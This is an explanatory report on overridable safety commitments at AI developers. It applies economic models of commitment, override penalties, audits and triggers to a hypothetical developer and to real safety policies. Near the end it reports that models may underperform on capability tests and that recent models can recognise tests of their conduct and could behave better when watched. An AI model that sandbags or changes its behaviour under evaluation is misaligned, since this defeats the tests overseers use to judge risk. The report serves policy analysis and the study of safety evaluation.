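# Conditional pre-commitments that can be overridden or withdrawn: design, legitimacy and AI developers' safety policies

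## What a conditional pre-commitment is and why AI developers make them

A conditional pre-commitment is a promise to act in a stated way if a stated condition is met. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published many of them, usually in the form "if a model can do X, we will not release it without safeguard Y". Most leave the company some power to override, rewrite or withdraw them, and their value depends largely on who holds that power and when they may use it.

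The standard illustration comes from book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. She says he may listen so long as nobody else does. He passes the warning on to his crew and orders them to tie him upright to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be freed. Then he stops their ears with wax. When the singing starts, he signals with his brows to be freed, and two of the men add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

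The *trigger* is the condition that calls for the promised action, here Ulysses's plea to be untied. The *response* is to bind him with more rope. An *override* would set the response aside on one occasion while leaving the order in force, for example if the crew had not tightened the ropes because they were already cutting into him. *Release* ends the obligation. Ulysses sets the terms but has no power after that. The crew judge whether the trigger has occurred, carry out the response, and decide on release. They could also override the response at any moment, since their hands are free. Ulysses never tells them when to untie him, so they have to work that out themselves, apparently with the wax still in their ears.

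Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks graduate students how the shipmates in this scene know which Ulysses to trust. They can tell fairly easily, because they heard about the song beforehand and can recognise his plea to be untied as its effect. The economist Thomas Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, asked a harder question. If a friend makes us promise to restrain him later, and when the time comes he releases us from that promise, must we still keep it, and may we? Outsiders judging a company usually lack the crew's advance knowledge. When the company later relaxes a safety rule, it may be surrendering to the pressure the rule was meant to resist or correcting a mistake in the rule, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

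### Predictions, plans, promises and threats

A developer that writes "we expect our security to be strong enough by spring" has made a prediction. If its security is not strong enough by then, the developer was wrong, but it has not broken a commitment.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory (Bratman 1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans that organise what people do over time and with one another. A plan is settled enough for hiring and budgets to go ahead, but its owner can revise it when the reasons change without having to answer to anyone. Anthropic's version history of its safety policy (Anthropic 2026) contains both a plan and a commitment. The October 2024 policy required the company to upgrade to a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, if a model reached certain levels of ability. Below that requirement, the company described the protections it was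 then designing and labelled those descriptions non-binding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that a promisor owes the promised act specifically to the person who received the promise, and that on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account, this person gains temporary authority over what the promisor does. The recipient can therefore release the promisor, but the promisor cannot release herself. Most published AI safety policies fit this account badly, because it is unclear who the recipient is and the company keeps the power to change the text. *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* defends a category that fits them better, a "commitment" in which someone takes on a real obligation to another person but keeps the power to release herself from it. This contradicts the widespread view that a duty is not a duty if its bearer can cancel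 it at will.

A threat is also conditional, but its trigger is another person's action, which it is meant to prevent. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a threat is odd when carrying it out would also hurt the threatener, who has no wish to do so before or after the other person acts and does best if the occasion never arises. The trigger in an AI safety policy is normally a fact about the developer's own model, and the developer may fully expect to reach it.

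### Why giving up options can help

The same essay is the source of the idea that people can gain by removing their own options. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, he has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the buyer's limit. But suppose the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore refuse to pay more, and the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

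This works only if the seller can see the bet. A hidden bet limits the buyer's flexibility and gains him nothing. A more important weakness for this report is that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller can threaten to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. Schelling observed that the bet moves the negotiation to someone else, in the hope that this person will be harder to reach or tempt. A commitment is therefore about as strong as the reluctance of whoever can cancel it. If a company's own board can cancel the rule, the people to persuade are inside the company and easy to reach.

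Schelling first studied commitment in bargaining and only later applied it to what he called self-management, as he recalled in a short 1993 retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. The two uses differ in whether anyone else has to know about the commitment. In his lectures on self-command, a traveller who knows he will want to watch tonight's film, but wishes he wouldn't, asks for a hotel room without a television. Schelling said he would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The traveller is guarding against his own later choice, so his commitment works even if nobody else knows about it. The house buyer is trying to change what somebody else does, so that person has to know about his commitment.

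Jon Elster, a political theorist who has written two books on self-binding, explains in the chapter *Ulysses Revisited* that people bind themselves against passion, against changes in their preferences and against time inconsistency, where the plan that is best in advance is no longer the one they prefer when the time comes. They do it by removing options, by making options costlier or slower to reach, or by keeping themselves from learning that the options exist. Ulysses uses rope to remove his own option and puts wax in his crew's ears to keep them ignorant, so he binds others as well as himself. Elster (2000) takes up the binding of others in the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, where he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. He finds the remark too stark but closer to the truth about constitutions than his own earlier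 view. It is also a useful check on corporate policies, since the executives who adopt a rule also bind their staff and their successors.

### Override, amendment and withdrawal

Northmoor, a hypothetical AI developer, publishes one rule: if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, Northmoor will not release it until outside testers have tried for thirty days to get that guidance from it and failed. In March, a new model turns out to have this ability.

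Suppose the chief executive releases the model on day ten because doctors want it for work on an outbreak, but leaves the thirty-day testing rule in place for the next model. This is an *override*. If the rule allows a shorter test in a public-health emergency, the chief executive has used an *escape clause*. Otherwise, the release breaks the rule. If the board instead changes "thirty days" to "ten days" for every model from now on, that is an *amendment*, and if it deletes the rule, that is a *withdrawal*. An outsider who saw only the release date could not tell these apart. They differ in how much testing the next model must undergo, which is thirty days after an override, ten after an amendment and none after a withdrawal.

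### How the idea reached AI developers

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

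Karnofsky (2024) states the scheme plainly in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays. He had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In his worked example, the trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines someone with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months.

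In response, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from extracting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development earlier, once warning signs appear. The rule is attractive partly because people can accept it even if they disagree about when the capability will arrive. Those who expect it soon will expect real safeguards soon, while those who think it is far off will expect the rule to require little beyond some testing.

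Karnofsky gives three purposes for policies of this kind. They push a company to get its safeguards ready in time, they try out practices that regulators might later require, and they build agreement about which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them. He has since said that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that the policies can serve the first two purposes even if the commitments are not ironclad. Such commitments are much weaker than the house buyer's bet. Only the first purpose concerns the company's own later conduct, and the pressure on the company comes mainly from the embarrassment of missing a standard it has publicly tied to safety. Many outsiders nonetheless read the early policies as binding, and some of the later dispute over changing them comes from that difference. Even in 2024, Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies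 racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to take over.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. It defined "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous organisms, with stricter protections at each level. It also committed the company to pause deployment and development where needed to meet them, a commitment Anthropic removed in 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed within months. It graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk, and allowed deployment only of models graded "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, listed dangerous capability levels and a range of protections but did not specify which protections each level required, so the company would choose its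 response case by case when a model reached one.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies said they would produce similar frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. The number of developers with a published framework has since risen from three to twelve, and California and the European Union have given these documents a role in law. The frameworks have also kept changing. Anthropic lists eight versions of the RSP between September 2023 and May 2026.

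### A real clause taken apart

The Seoul text contains one of the strongest statements the companies have jointly signed. They commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds, the levels of severe risk that each company is to define as intolerable. Under the preceding sentence, the companies assess the remaining risk themselves.

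| Part | What the clause provides | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Where the threshold lies, and whether "cannot" covers a safeguard that is merely slow or expensive |
| Response | No development and no deployment | Whether a training run already under way must stop, and what happens to weights that already exist |
| Judge | The developer | Which person or body inside the company decides, and on what evidence |
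| Override | Nothing | Whether an emergency, or a rival's conduct, would excuse going ahead |
| Amendment | Nothing | Whether the developer may raise a threshold when a model comes near it |
| Release | Nothing | What would end the ban, and who would confirm it |

Ulysses's order also did not cover release, but it left the judging to men who could not hear the song. Here the developer bound by the commitment does the judging itself. The lack of a rule on amendment probably matters most in practice, because a developer whose model exceeds the threshold could return to compliance by raising the threshold. Under the Seoul text, companies are to explain how they arrived at their thresholds and to take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate". Those terms would make it awkward for a company to raise a threshold quietly, though the clause does not forbid it.

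## The trade-off between credibility and flexibility

A developer that can raise its own threshold will be most tempted to do so when a model is about to cross it. Economists have studied this kind of temptation since the 1970s, mostly in governments and central banks. In their terms, a rule is credible if others expect the rule-maker to follow it, and the rule-maker has flexibility if she can respond to facts nobody foresaw when the rule was written. Adding a way out of the rule usually increases flexibility but reduces credibility.

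### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each date than by following a fixed rule. This holds even if the government knows exactly how its policies work and everyone agrees on what its goals should be.

One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would be best off with no houses there, but once houses are built, the best remaining choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. If people believed the government would never build these, they would not build the houses. Because they know it will, they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees. The government makes the right choice at each point, given the situation it faces.

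The general argument needs only two periods. Write a₁ and a₂ for what people do in each period, p₂ for the government's policy in the second, and S for social welfare. When the second period arrives, a₁ is already history. A government choosing afresh therefore counts the direct effect of p₂ on welfare and its effect through a₂, and nothing else. Kydland and Prescott call a policy chosen this way "consistent". A government that planned p₂ in advance would also count this term:

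(∂a₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂a₁ + (∂S/∂a₂)(∂a₂/∂a₁)]

The term before the brackets measures how much people's early behaviour responds to the policy they expect later. The term in brackets measures how that behaviour affects welfare, both directly and through what people do next. The consistent policy is also the best one only if one of these terms is zero. Otherwise it falls short even if the later government weighs the whole future correctly, because that government has no reason to consider the effect its choice has already had on people who anticipated it.

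Their main application was inflation. In the model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government that wants more jobs is tempted to inflate by surprise. People understand this and expect the inflation, so the country ends up with higher prices and no extra jobs.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of houses on the flood plain is whatever other people build in the expectation of a release, such as customers' products or leased data centres. Once these exist, holding a model back does more damage than before, and the developer may then have good reasons to release it. Most developers are also tempted to release because they gain in ways that the rest of the world does not, though Kydland and Prescott's result does not depend on this temptation.

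### What an override should cost

Northmoor, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has a model that has met the trigger, so its rule requires it to hold the model back. Let x be the value to the world of releasing it anyway. When Northmoor wrote the rule, x was equally likely to be any value from −10 to 6, so a release would do harm on average. The chief executive knows x by the time she decides. Releasing the model would also bring her a private gain of b = 4 in pay and prestige, which is not part of x. She loses c if she overrides the rule, so she releases the model when x + b > c.

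With no commitment, c is zero and she releases whenever x is above −4. Releases with x between −4 and 4 cancel out on average, so the expected value to the world comes from x between 4 and 6. Those values average 5 and come up one time in eight, which gives 0.625. Under an unbreakable commitment she never releases, so the expected value is 0. Under a commitment she can override with c equal to 4, she releases only when x is above 0, and the expected value is 1.125.

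| Arrangement | Expected value to the world if b = 4 | If b = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 0.625 | −0.875 |
| Unbreakable commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Override at a price of 4, which she alone bears | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| Override at a price of 8, which she alone bears | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| Override at a price of 4, which is also a loss to the world | −0.375 | −1.875 |

The best penalty for overriding the commitment, c, equals the temptation, b. The two then cancel, and the chief executive releases the model exactly when the world gains from it. If no override with a penalty is available, the table shows that an unbreakable rule is better than no commitment once b is above 6, because without a commitment the harmful releases then outweigh the good ones.

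Designers of such rules are most likely to overlook the last row. She overrides in 37.5 percent of cases when b = 4, and if each override also imposes a penalty of 4 on the world, the world loses 1.5 on average, which is more than the whole gain. Even a shared penalty of 1 lowers the expected value from 0.625 to about 0.28, and a shared penalty of 2 lowers it to zero. The economist Maurice Obstfeld reached the same conclusion about governments. His *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) called for penalties that hurt only the policymaker, such as a salary cut that goes to the government's budget.

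Public embarrassment is an imperfect penalty for overriding a safety commitment. It hurts the company, but it also harms the rest of the world if one developer's override leads people to distrust every developer's safety policy. If the penalty is a fine, the shareholders may pay it while the chief executive keeps her bonus.

Setting the right penalty c for an override requires knowing b, which outsiders rarely do. As long as c − b lies between −10 and 6, the expected value is (36 − (c − b)²)/32, so missing the right penalty by 2 lowers it by 0.125 and missing by 4 lowers it by 0.5. Outside that range, setting the penalty too low is worse than setting it too high, because too low a penalty lets every release through, which is worth −2, while too high a penalty makes the rule unbreakable, which is worth 0.

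If the temptation b is equally likely to be 0 or 8, a price of 4, the average, is sensible and yields 0.625 in either case. But if b is equally likely to be 0 or 14, a price of 7, again the average, yields about −0.2, while a price of 14 yields about 0.56. When the temptation is very uncertain, it is better to set the price for the higher possible value.

### Overrides in monetary policy

Economists proposed rules with exits because strict rules and full discretion both had obvious faults. In *Monetary Policy Strategies* (1988; journal version 1989), Flood and Isard argued for combining a simple rule that outsiders can verify with some discretion. They held that the usual arguments against simple rules lose their force once the central bank follows such a mixed strategy.

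Obstfeld worked through a formal version of this idea for a country with a fixed exchange rate. The government keeps the rate fixed while shocks to employment stay within a set band, and may do what it thinks best when they fall outside it. Wider discretion helps the government stabilise employment in bad times, but it also leads people to allow for a devaluation when they negotiate wages at all other times. The best band balances these two effects. The weakness of this arrangement is that somebody must enforce the band, and Obstfeld admitted that an authority able to do so could enforce a better rule instead.

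In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed an alternative to Flood and Isard's arrangement. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little when output falls, so the government keeps the power to override the banker at a fixed cost. After a small shock, an override isn't worth the cost, so the banker acts independently. After an extreme shock, the banker knows the government would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. If the government can choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override, it does better than with a fully independent banker, whether that banker shares society's preferences or is stricter on inflation.

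Lohmann's arrangement separates the person who applies the rule from the person who can override it. Northmoor could copy it by having a strict safety officer decide on releases and letting the board overrule the officer, with a penalty for doing so. If her result carries over, outsiders could learn little about how much the override power matters by counting overrides, because the officer would give way before the board had to use that power. The model doesn't specify who would impose the penalty on the board. Schelling's house buyer had the same difficulty, since the third party who held his bet could be persuaded to cancel it.

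Outsiders who don't know how tempted a company is to break its rule, or what it would lose by doing so, may have to treat credibility as a probability. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best possible plan and then breaks it with a constant probability. If b is 8, and Northmoor's rule holds 80 percent of the time and is worthless otherwise, its expected value is −0.175. But a constant probability is a strong simplification for a safety policy, because a company will feel more pressure to break the rule when more money is at stake.

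### Minimum requirements and audits

A penalty for overriding a commitment suits a yes-or-no decision. Many safety commitments concern an amount, such as the number of days of testing, and the designer can also limit how far that amount can vary.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which options a person should leave open to a later self. The later self will know how badly he needs money, which the earlier self cannot know, but he will also be tempted to spend too much. Because nobody else can verify the need, the person cannot sign a contract that depends on it. The model also rules out insurance, so the earlier self can only remove options.

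The later self gives savings only a fraction β of the weight the earlier self would give them, so someone whose real need is θ behaves like an untempted person whose need is θ/β. If the greatest possible need is 1.5 and β is 0.8, a person with a real need of 1.3 will want to spend as much as an untempted person with a need of 1.625. Even the greatest possible need would not justify a request that large, so the earlier self loses nothing by treating all such requests alike.

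Amador and colleagues proved that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, this minimum is enough, and the person can choose freely above it. Nearly every distribution meets the condition when temptation is mild. When a distribution doesn't, the best arrangement is more complicated and may, for example, also remove some options in the middle of the range. Stronger temptation requires a higher minimum, which leaves the person less freedom.

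Northmoor's thirty-day testing rule is a minimum of this kind, since the company may test for longer but not for less. On this reasoning, a company under heavier commercial pressure should accept a longer minimum. The drawback of such a rule is that it applies equally to a false emergency and to a real one in which ten days of testing would be right.

*Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) adds an audit to the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. In its model, a principal sets the rules for an agent, such as a division manager who knows more about a project than headquarters does but always wants to spend more on it. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave well, but she can pay for an audit that reveals without error what the agent knows, and so whether the extra spending is justified.

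If audits are cheap enough, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent chooses freely up to a cap, and if the cap constrains him badly enough, he can ask for an audit and receive the efficient amount. Auditing everyone is never best, however cheap the audits are. Because of the audits, even agents who never ask for one can no longer exaggerate their need.

When audits are more expensive, the principal may do better to audit only middling requests and leave the largest unaudited. She then has to let agents who make the largest requests overspend so heavily that those in the middle would rather face an audit than imitate them. This requires an unusual ability to commit, because she must stick to outcomes she knows are inefficient. Halac and Yared showed that a principal without this ability should use a threshold with an escape clause whenever auditing is worthwhile. A company's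 board or a regulator is probably closer to that position.

Governments already use rules that can be overridden. Germany's parliament, for instance, can approve a temporary breach of the national fiscal rule in an emergency. Beshkar and Bond (2017), in *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements*, found the same structure in world trade rules, which let a government set any tariff below a negotiated cap but require it to prove that its circumstances justify going higher.

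Suppose Northmoor may release the model only if an audit finds that x is above zero, and each audit leaves the world worse off by 1. The chief executive has no reason to request an audit when x is negative, so she requests one in 37.5 percent of cases, and the expected value is 0.75. This is less than the 1.125 from a perfectly chosen price, but it is the same whether b is 4 or 8. The rule therefore doesn't require anyone to know how tempted she is, as long as the auditor can measure x.

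### When people expect the exit to be used

This report has so far treated Northmoor's temptation as a fixed number. Obstfeld's main result, published in a journal in 1997, is that expecting an exit can itself create the pressure to exit.

In his model, workers and firms agree on wages one period ahead. If they expect the government to devalue the currency, they set higher wages to offset the price rises that would follow. If the government then keeps the exchange rate fixed, those wages are too high for employers and unemployment rises. The government can reduce unemployment by devaluing, which confirms what people expected. If they had expected the rate to hold, wages would have been lower and the government might have had no reason to devalue.

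In Obstfeld's model, a government that devalues suffers a fixed political penalty. He set this penalty at the level that ought to produce the best result, then calculated which outcomes were possible. He measured the harm of each outcome as the percentage by which economic shocks would have to grow under an ideal, fully binding policy to do as much damage.

| Government | Best outcome with an exit | Other possible outcomes with the same exit | Fixed rate with no exit |
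|---|---|---|---|
| Weak temptation to inflate, low readiness to accommodate expectations | 26 | None | 41 |
| Weak temptation, very high readiness | 137 | 150 | 216 |
| Strong temptation, very high readiness | 190 | 265 | 216 |
| Strong temptation, fairly high readiness | 87 | 240 and 329 | 100 |

The best outcome with an exit beats a fixed rate in every row. But for a government with a strong temptation to devalue, the same exit, with the same penalty for using it, can also lead to results much worse than having no exit. In the third row, the government devalues in 13.5 percent of periods in the good outcome and 44.6 percent in the bad one. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of real economies, but the last row does not look extreme. Its government scores 0.75 on Obstfeld's scale of readiness to accommodate, which runs from 0 to 1, and he put a dedicated inflation fighter at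 about 0.74.

An expected exit also does harm when it isn't used, because wages and unemployment stay high while the government keeps the exchange rate fixed. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well, where unemployment was 12.0 percent in 1989 against a European Community average of 9.6 percent. The 1996 version of *Destabilizing effects of exchange-rate escape clauses* adds that a switch from one outcome to another can look like a sudden speculative attack. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) reviewed other ways such crises can feed themselves and judged that recent statistical evidence seemed to support their practical importance.

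The same thing can happen at Northmoor. Suppose customers and investors build their plans around the new model if they think its release is more likely than not, and that their pressure then raises the chief executive's b from 4 to 12. The price of an override is 4. If they do not expect a release, she overrides in 37.5 percent of cases, so their expectation is correct, and the expected value is 1.125. If they expect one, she overrides in 87.5 percent of cases, so their expectation is again correct, but the expected value is −0.875.

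Northmoor can rule out the bad outcome by raising the penalty for using the exit to 10. But a chief executive with the original temptation of 4 would then never release the model, so the exit would be worthless. Obstfeld similarly concluded that governments may do best to make the penalty prohibitively high where the risk of the bad outcome is substantial.

An exit that depends on an audit is less exposed to this problem. If the auditor approves a release only when x is above zero, customers and investors cannot make approval more likely by pressuring the chief executive. They can still influence the result, as the house builders on the flood plain did. If enough people come to depend on the model, withholding it will hurt them, which raises x.

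### How far a developer resembles a central bank

Monetary policy and AI developers' safety policies share the most important features of these economic models. A developer knows more about its AI model than outsiders do, just as a government may know more about an economic shock than wage-setters do. The developer also gains from releasing the model, and other people, including rival developers, make decisions in advance based on what they expect it to do.

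Central banks and frontier developers differ greatly in how often they face the decision. Obstfeld ranked policies by their average results over many periods, and assumed that the public had full and accurate information about the government's incentives. A central bank makes so many decisions that people can form a fair idea of what it will tolerate. A frontier developer may meet a serious trigger only a handful of times, with a different model and perhaps different executives each time. Those would be too few cases for outsiders to estimate b, or for anyone to find the right penalty for overriding a commitment by trial and error.

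Obstfeld also assumed that today's decision has no effect on the future, so a mistaken devaluation causes only one period of unnecessary inflation. Published model weights, however, cannot be recalled once others have copied them, while a developer that holds a model back can still release it later. The developer should therefore compare releasing now with waiting. If waiting is worth 2 to the world, the release should go ahead only when x is above 2, and the right penalty is b + 2. The penalty is also weaker when the possible harm is very large, because a chief executive cannot forfeit more than she has, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody able to collect it.

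The comparison is probably weakest on measurement. Anyone can see that a government has devalued, and statistical offices publish the inflation rate. But the results of testing whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen depend on who tests it, how hard they try and what they count as success. Halac and Yared assume a perfect audit, which does not yet exist for questions like this.

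Measurement error has much the same effect as temptation. If the chief executive sincerely overestimates x by 3, she behaves exactly as if her private gain were 3 higher, and outsiders cannot tell the difference. Unbiased errors also reduce the value of an exit. Suppose the price is right but her tests overstate or understate x by 3, with equal probability, and she takes the results at face value. The expected value then falls from 1.125 to about 0.84. If the errors are as large as 6, it falls to zero, and Northmoor would do just as well with an unbreakable rule.

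## Triggers: writing and testing the condition

Northmoor's rule applies to any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Someone at the company has to decide who counts as a novice, how much guidance is enough and which tests would show whether a model meets the condition. If nobody declares the trigger met, the rest of the commitment has no effect, however well Northmoor designed the response and the override.

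### What a trigger can measure

Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. One threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Developers can also base triggers on other things, and each choice has its own weakness.

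| Trigger | What someone measures | When the warning comes | How people can dispute or game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can do in tests | After training, ideally before release | Weak tests, or a model that underperforms |
| Estimated risk | Likely harm, given safeguards and attackers | Whenever someone makes the estimate | Almost every input is a judgement |
| Computing power | Resources used in training | Before training starts | Better algorithms get more from the same computers |
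| Training loss | How badly the model predicts text | During training | Choice of test text, and gains made after this stage |
| Incident | Harm or misbehaviour that has occurred | After the event | A company that monitors less finds less |
| Date | The calendar | Known from the start | Hard to dispute, but carries no information about the model |

An early-warning trigger can be a good reason to run a test, though it is usually a poor reason to stop work. In October 2024, Anthropic committed to a full round of testing whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold or six months of improvements made after initial training had accumulated. Only the test results could then require stronger safeguards.

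Reports at fixed intervals give less warning when progress speeds up. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If its models start improving twice as fast, they will improve as much in six months as they used to in a year. The company partly addresses this by promising a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly.

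Incident triggers don't require a forecast, but they depend on monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused access to an internal model after unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed, and had restored access after adding new tests and safeguards. A developer without monitoring would not have known to respond. Some frameworks also contain triggers based on what competitors do, which raise separate problems.

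### Writing a capability threshold

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out criteria for choosing which capabilities should have a trigger. The capability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and there should be a plausible account of how it would lead to harm. The harm should also be very large, with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. A model that helps fraudsters might not meet this threshold, because banks would probably improve their defences after the first incidents.

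Another of his criteria is that the safeguards should be difficult to build. If they are quick and cheap, the developer doesn't need a conditional commitment and can adopt them as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.

Karnofsky found the thresholds that companies had published by 2024 too vague to test properly. OpenAI's, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with creating a threat. The vagueness matters little while models are weak, since a model that cannot answer questions about biological weapons is below the threshold on any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, people can disagree about what a harder test should show.

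Karnofsky proposes describing a "limit eval" alongside each threshold, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within a year or so. For Northmoor, this might be a trial in which the model guides an amateur through a safe laboratory task as difficult as making the pathogen. Such a trial is slow and expensive, but the company can design cheaper tests of skills that the full task requires. A model that fails one of these would probably fail the trial too. A model that passes the trial might still be unable to cause harm outside the laboratory, but the company would have no practical test left to show this. Karnofsky argues that the company should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

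A test covers only the current model, and a more capable one may exist before the next test. Developers can allow for this with a *safety buffer*, by setting the alarm below the dangerous level. Suppose Northmoor tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model only just avoids the alarm, effective compute could grow almost fourfold before the next test, so a sixfold buffer would leave a 1.5-fold margin for error.

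Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 the company replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change test results, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer with confidence. This is a fair objection to the sixfold figure, but a weak reason to drop a numerical buffer altogether. When nobody knows how much a model's capabilities might increase between tests, a wider buffer is safer, even though it produces more false alarms.

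### Who has to prove what

The same revision changed the burden of proof. Anthropic had previously relied on tests specified in advance, but from October 2024 it required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under that rule, a developer must act unless it can rule out danger, instead of waiting until someone has shown that the danger is real.

The two rules are further apart than they may seem. Suppose Northmoor's assessors consider danger ruled out when they think the model is less than 5 percent likely to have the capability, and shown when they think it is more than 95 percent likely. Between those thresholds, the odds that the model has the capability rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. If a capable model passes a test 80 percent of the time and an incapable one passes 40 percent of the time, each pass doubles the odds. To go from the lower threshold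 to the upper one, the assessors would need nine passes in a row on independent tests, and a single failure would cut the odds to a third. Nobody can run the one decisive test, which would be to let a novice try to make a real weapon. The assessors' estimate may therefore stay between 5 and 95 percent for a long time.

Anthropic has been in this position since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that this was the first of the company's models to trigger them. It quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, who said the company's modelling suggested it "might be possible" for someone to use the model to try to synthesise something like COVID. Anthropic had not established that this was possible, but it applied the protections because it could no longer make a good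 enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky, who by then worked there.

Karnofsky calls this range the "grey zone". He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would reach early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for a public alarm to have a realistic chance of success. The ASL-3 protections worked tolerably well in the grey zone because Anthropic could put them in place without persuading anyone else. But a long pause meant to get governments or other developers to act needs evidence that convinces them, and the company may have to decide whether to pause long before that evidence exists.

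Ruling danger out is also becoming harder, as Chris Painter, policy director at METR, argued in a talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025). METR had built AI research tasks meant to occupy skilled people for eight hours, and language models already did about as well on them as people did in two hours. Months of work on a test might therefore reassure developers only briefly. Painter suggested that some triggers might have to be based on how people use a model or on incident reports. He also warned that developers tend to publish exploratory accounts of what a model did in testing, while the argument for safety requires an upper limit on what the model can do.

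Models may also recognise some of the tests. In November 2026, METR published a study of 19 tests of models' conduct and 36 tests of their abilities. It found that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake. A model that recognises a test of its conduct could behave better than usual, so an assessor who must rule out danger also has to rule out that the model changed its behaviour for the test.

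### How a severe response distorts the test

Suppose an assessor at Northmoor declares that a model has crossed a threshold only if

p × H > K

where p is the probability that the model has the capability, H is the harm that the response would avoid if it does, and K is the cost of declaring. Let H be 40. If the response is an extra month of monitoring and K is 1, the assessor declares at any probability above 2.5 percent. If the response is a halt to all training and K is 20, she waits until the probability exceeds 50 percent. At a K of 40 or more, she never declares at all. The evidence about the model is the same in each case.

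Northmoor is right to want better evidence for a halt than for a month of monitoring if the world would really lose 20 from the halt. But if 18 of that 20 is a loss only to the company, the right bar from the world's point of view is 5 percent, and the assessor is applying one ten times as high. Outsiders also tend to read "has not crossed the threshold" as a finding about the model, but at a K of 20 it is true whether the probability is 3 percent or 49 percent.

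Karnofsky has described pressure of this kind inside Anthropic. The company's policy before 2026 implied that it would unilaterally pause or slow down if a model reached the higher thresholds for advanced weapons development and automated AI research before very demanding safeguards were ready. He wrote that declaring that a model had reached these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little discernible public benefit. In the terms used above, K was very large and H, in his view, was small. He felt enormous pressure to declare that the models lacked the capabilities and that safeguards were on track, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

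His account deserves some weight, since employees rarely volunteer that their employer's risk assessments are under pressure. But it also supports his own position, because he had spent about a year pushing for the revision that removed the implied pause. He cites no case in which the pressure changed a result, and outsiders cannot look for one without knowing the probabilities the assessors had in mind.

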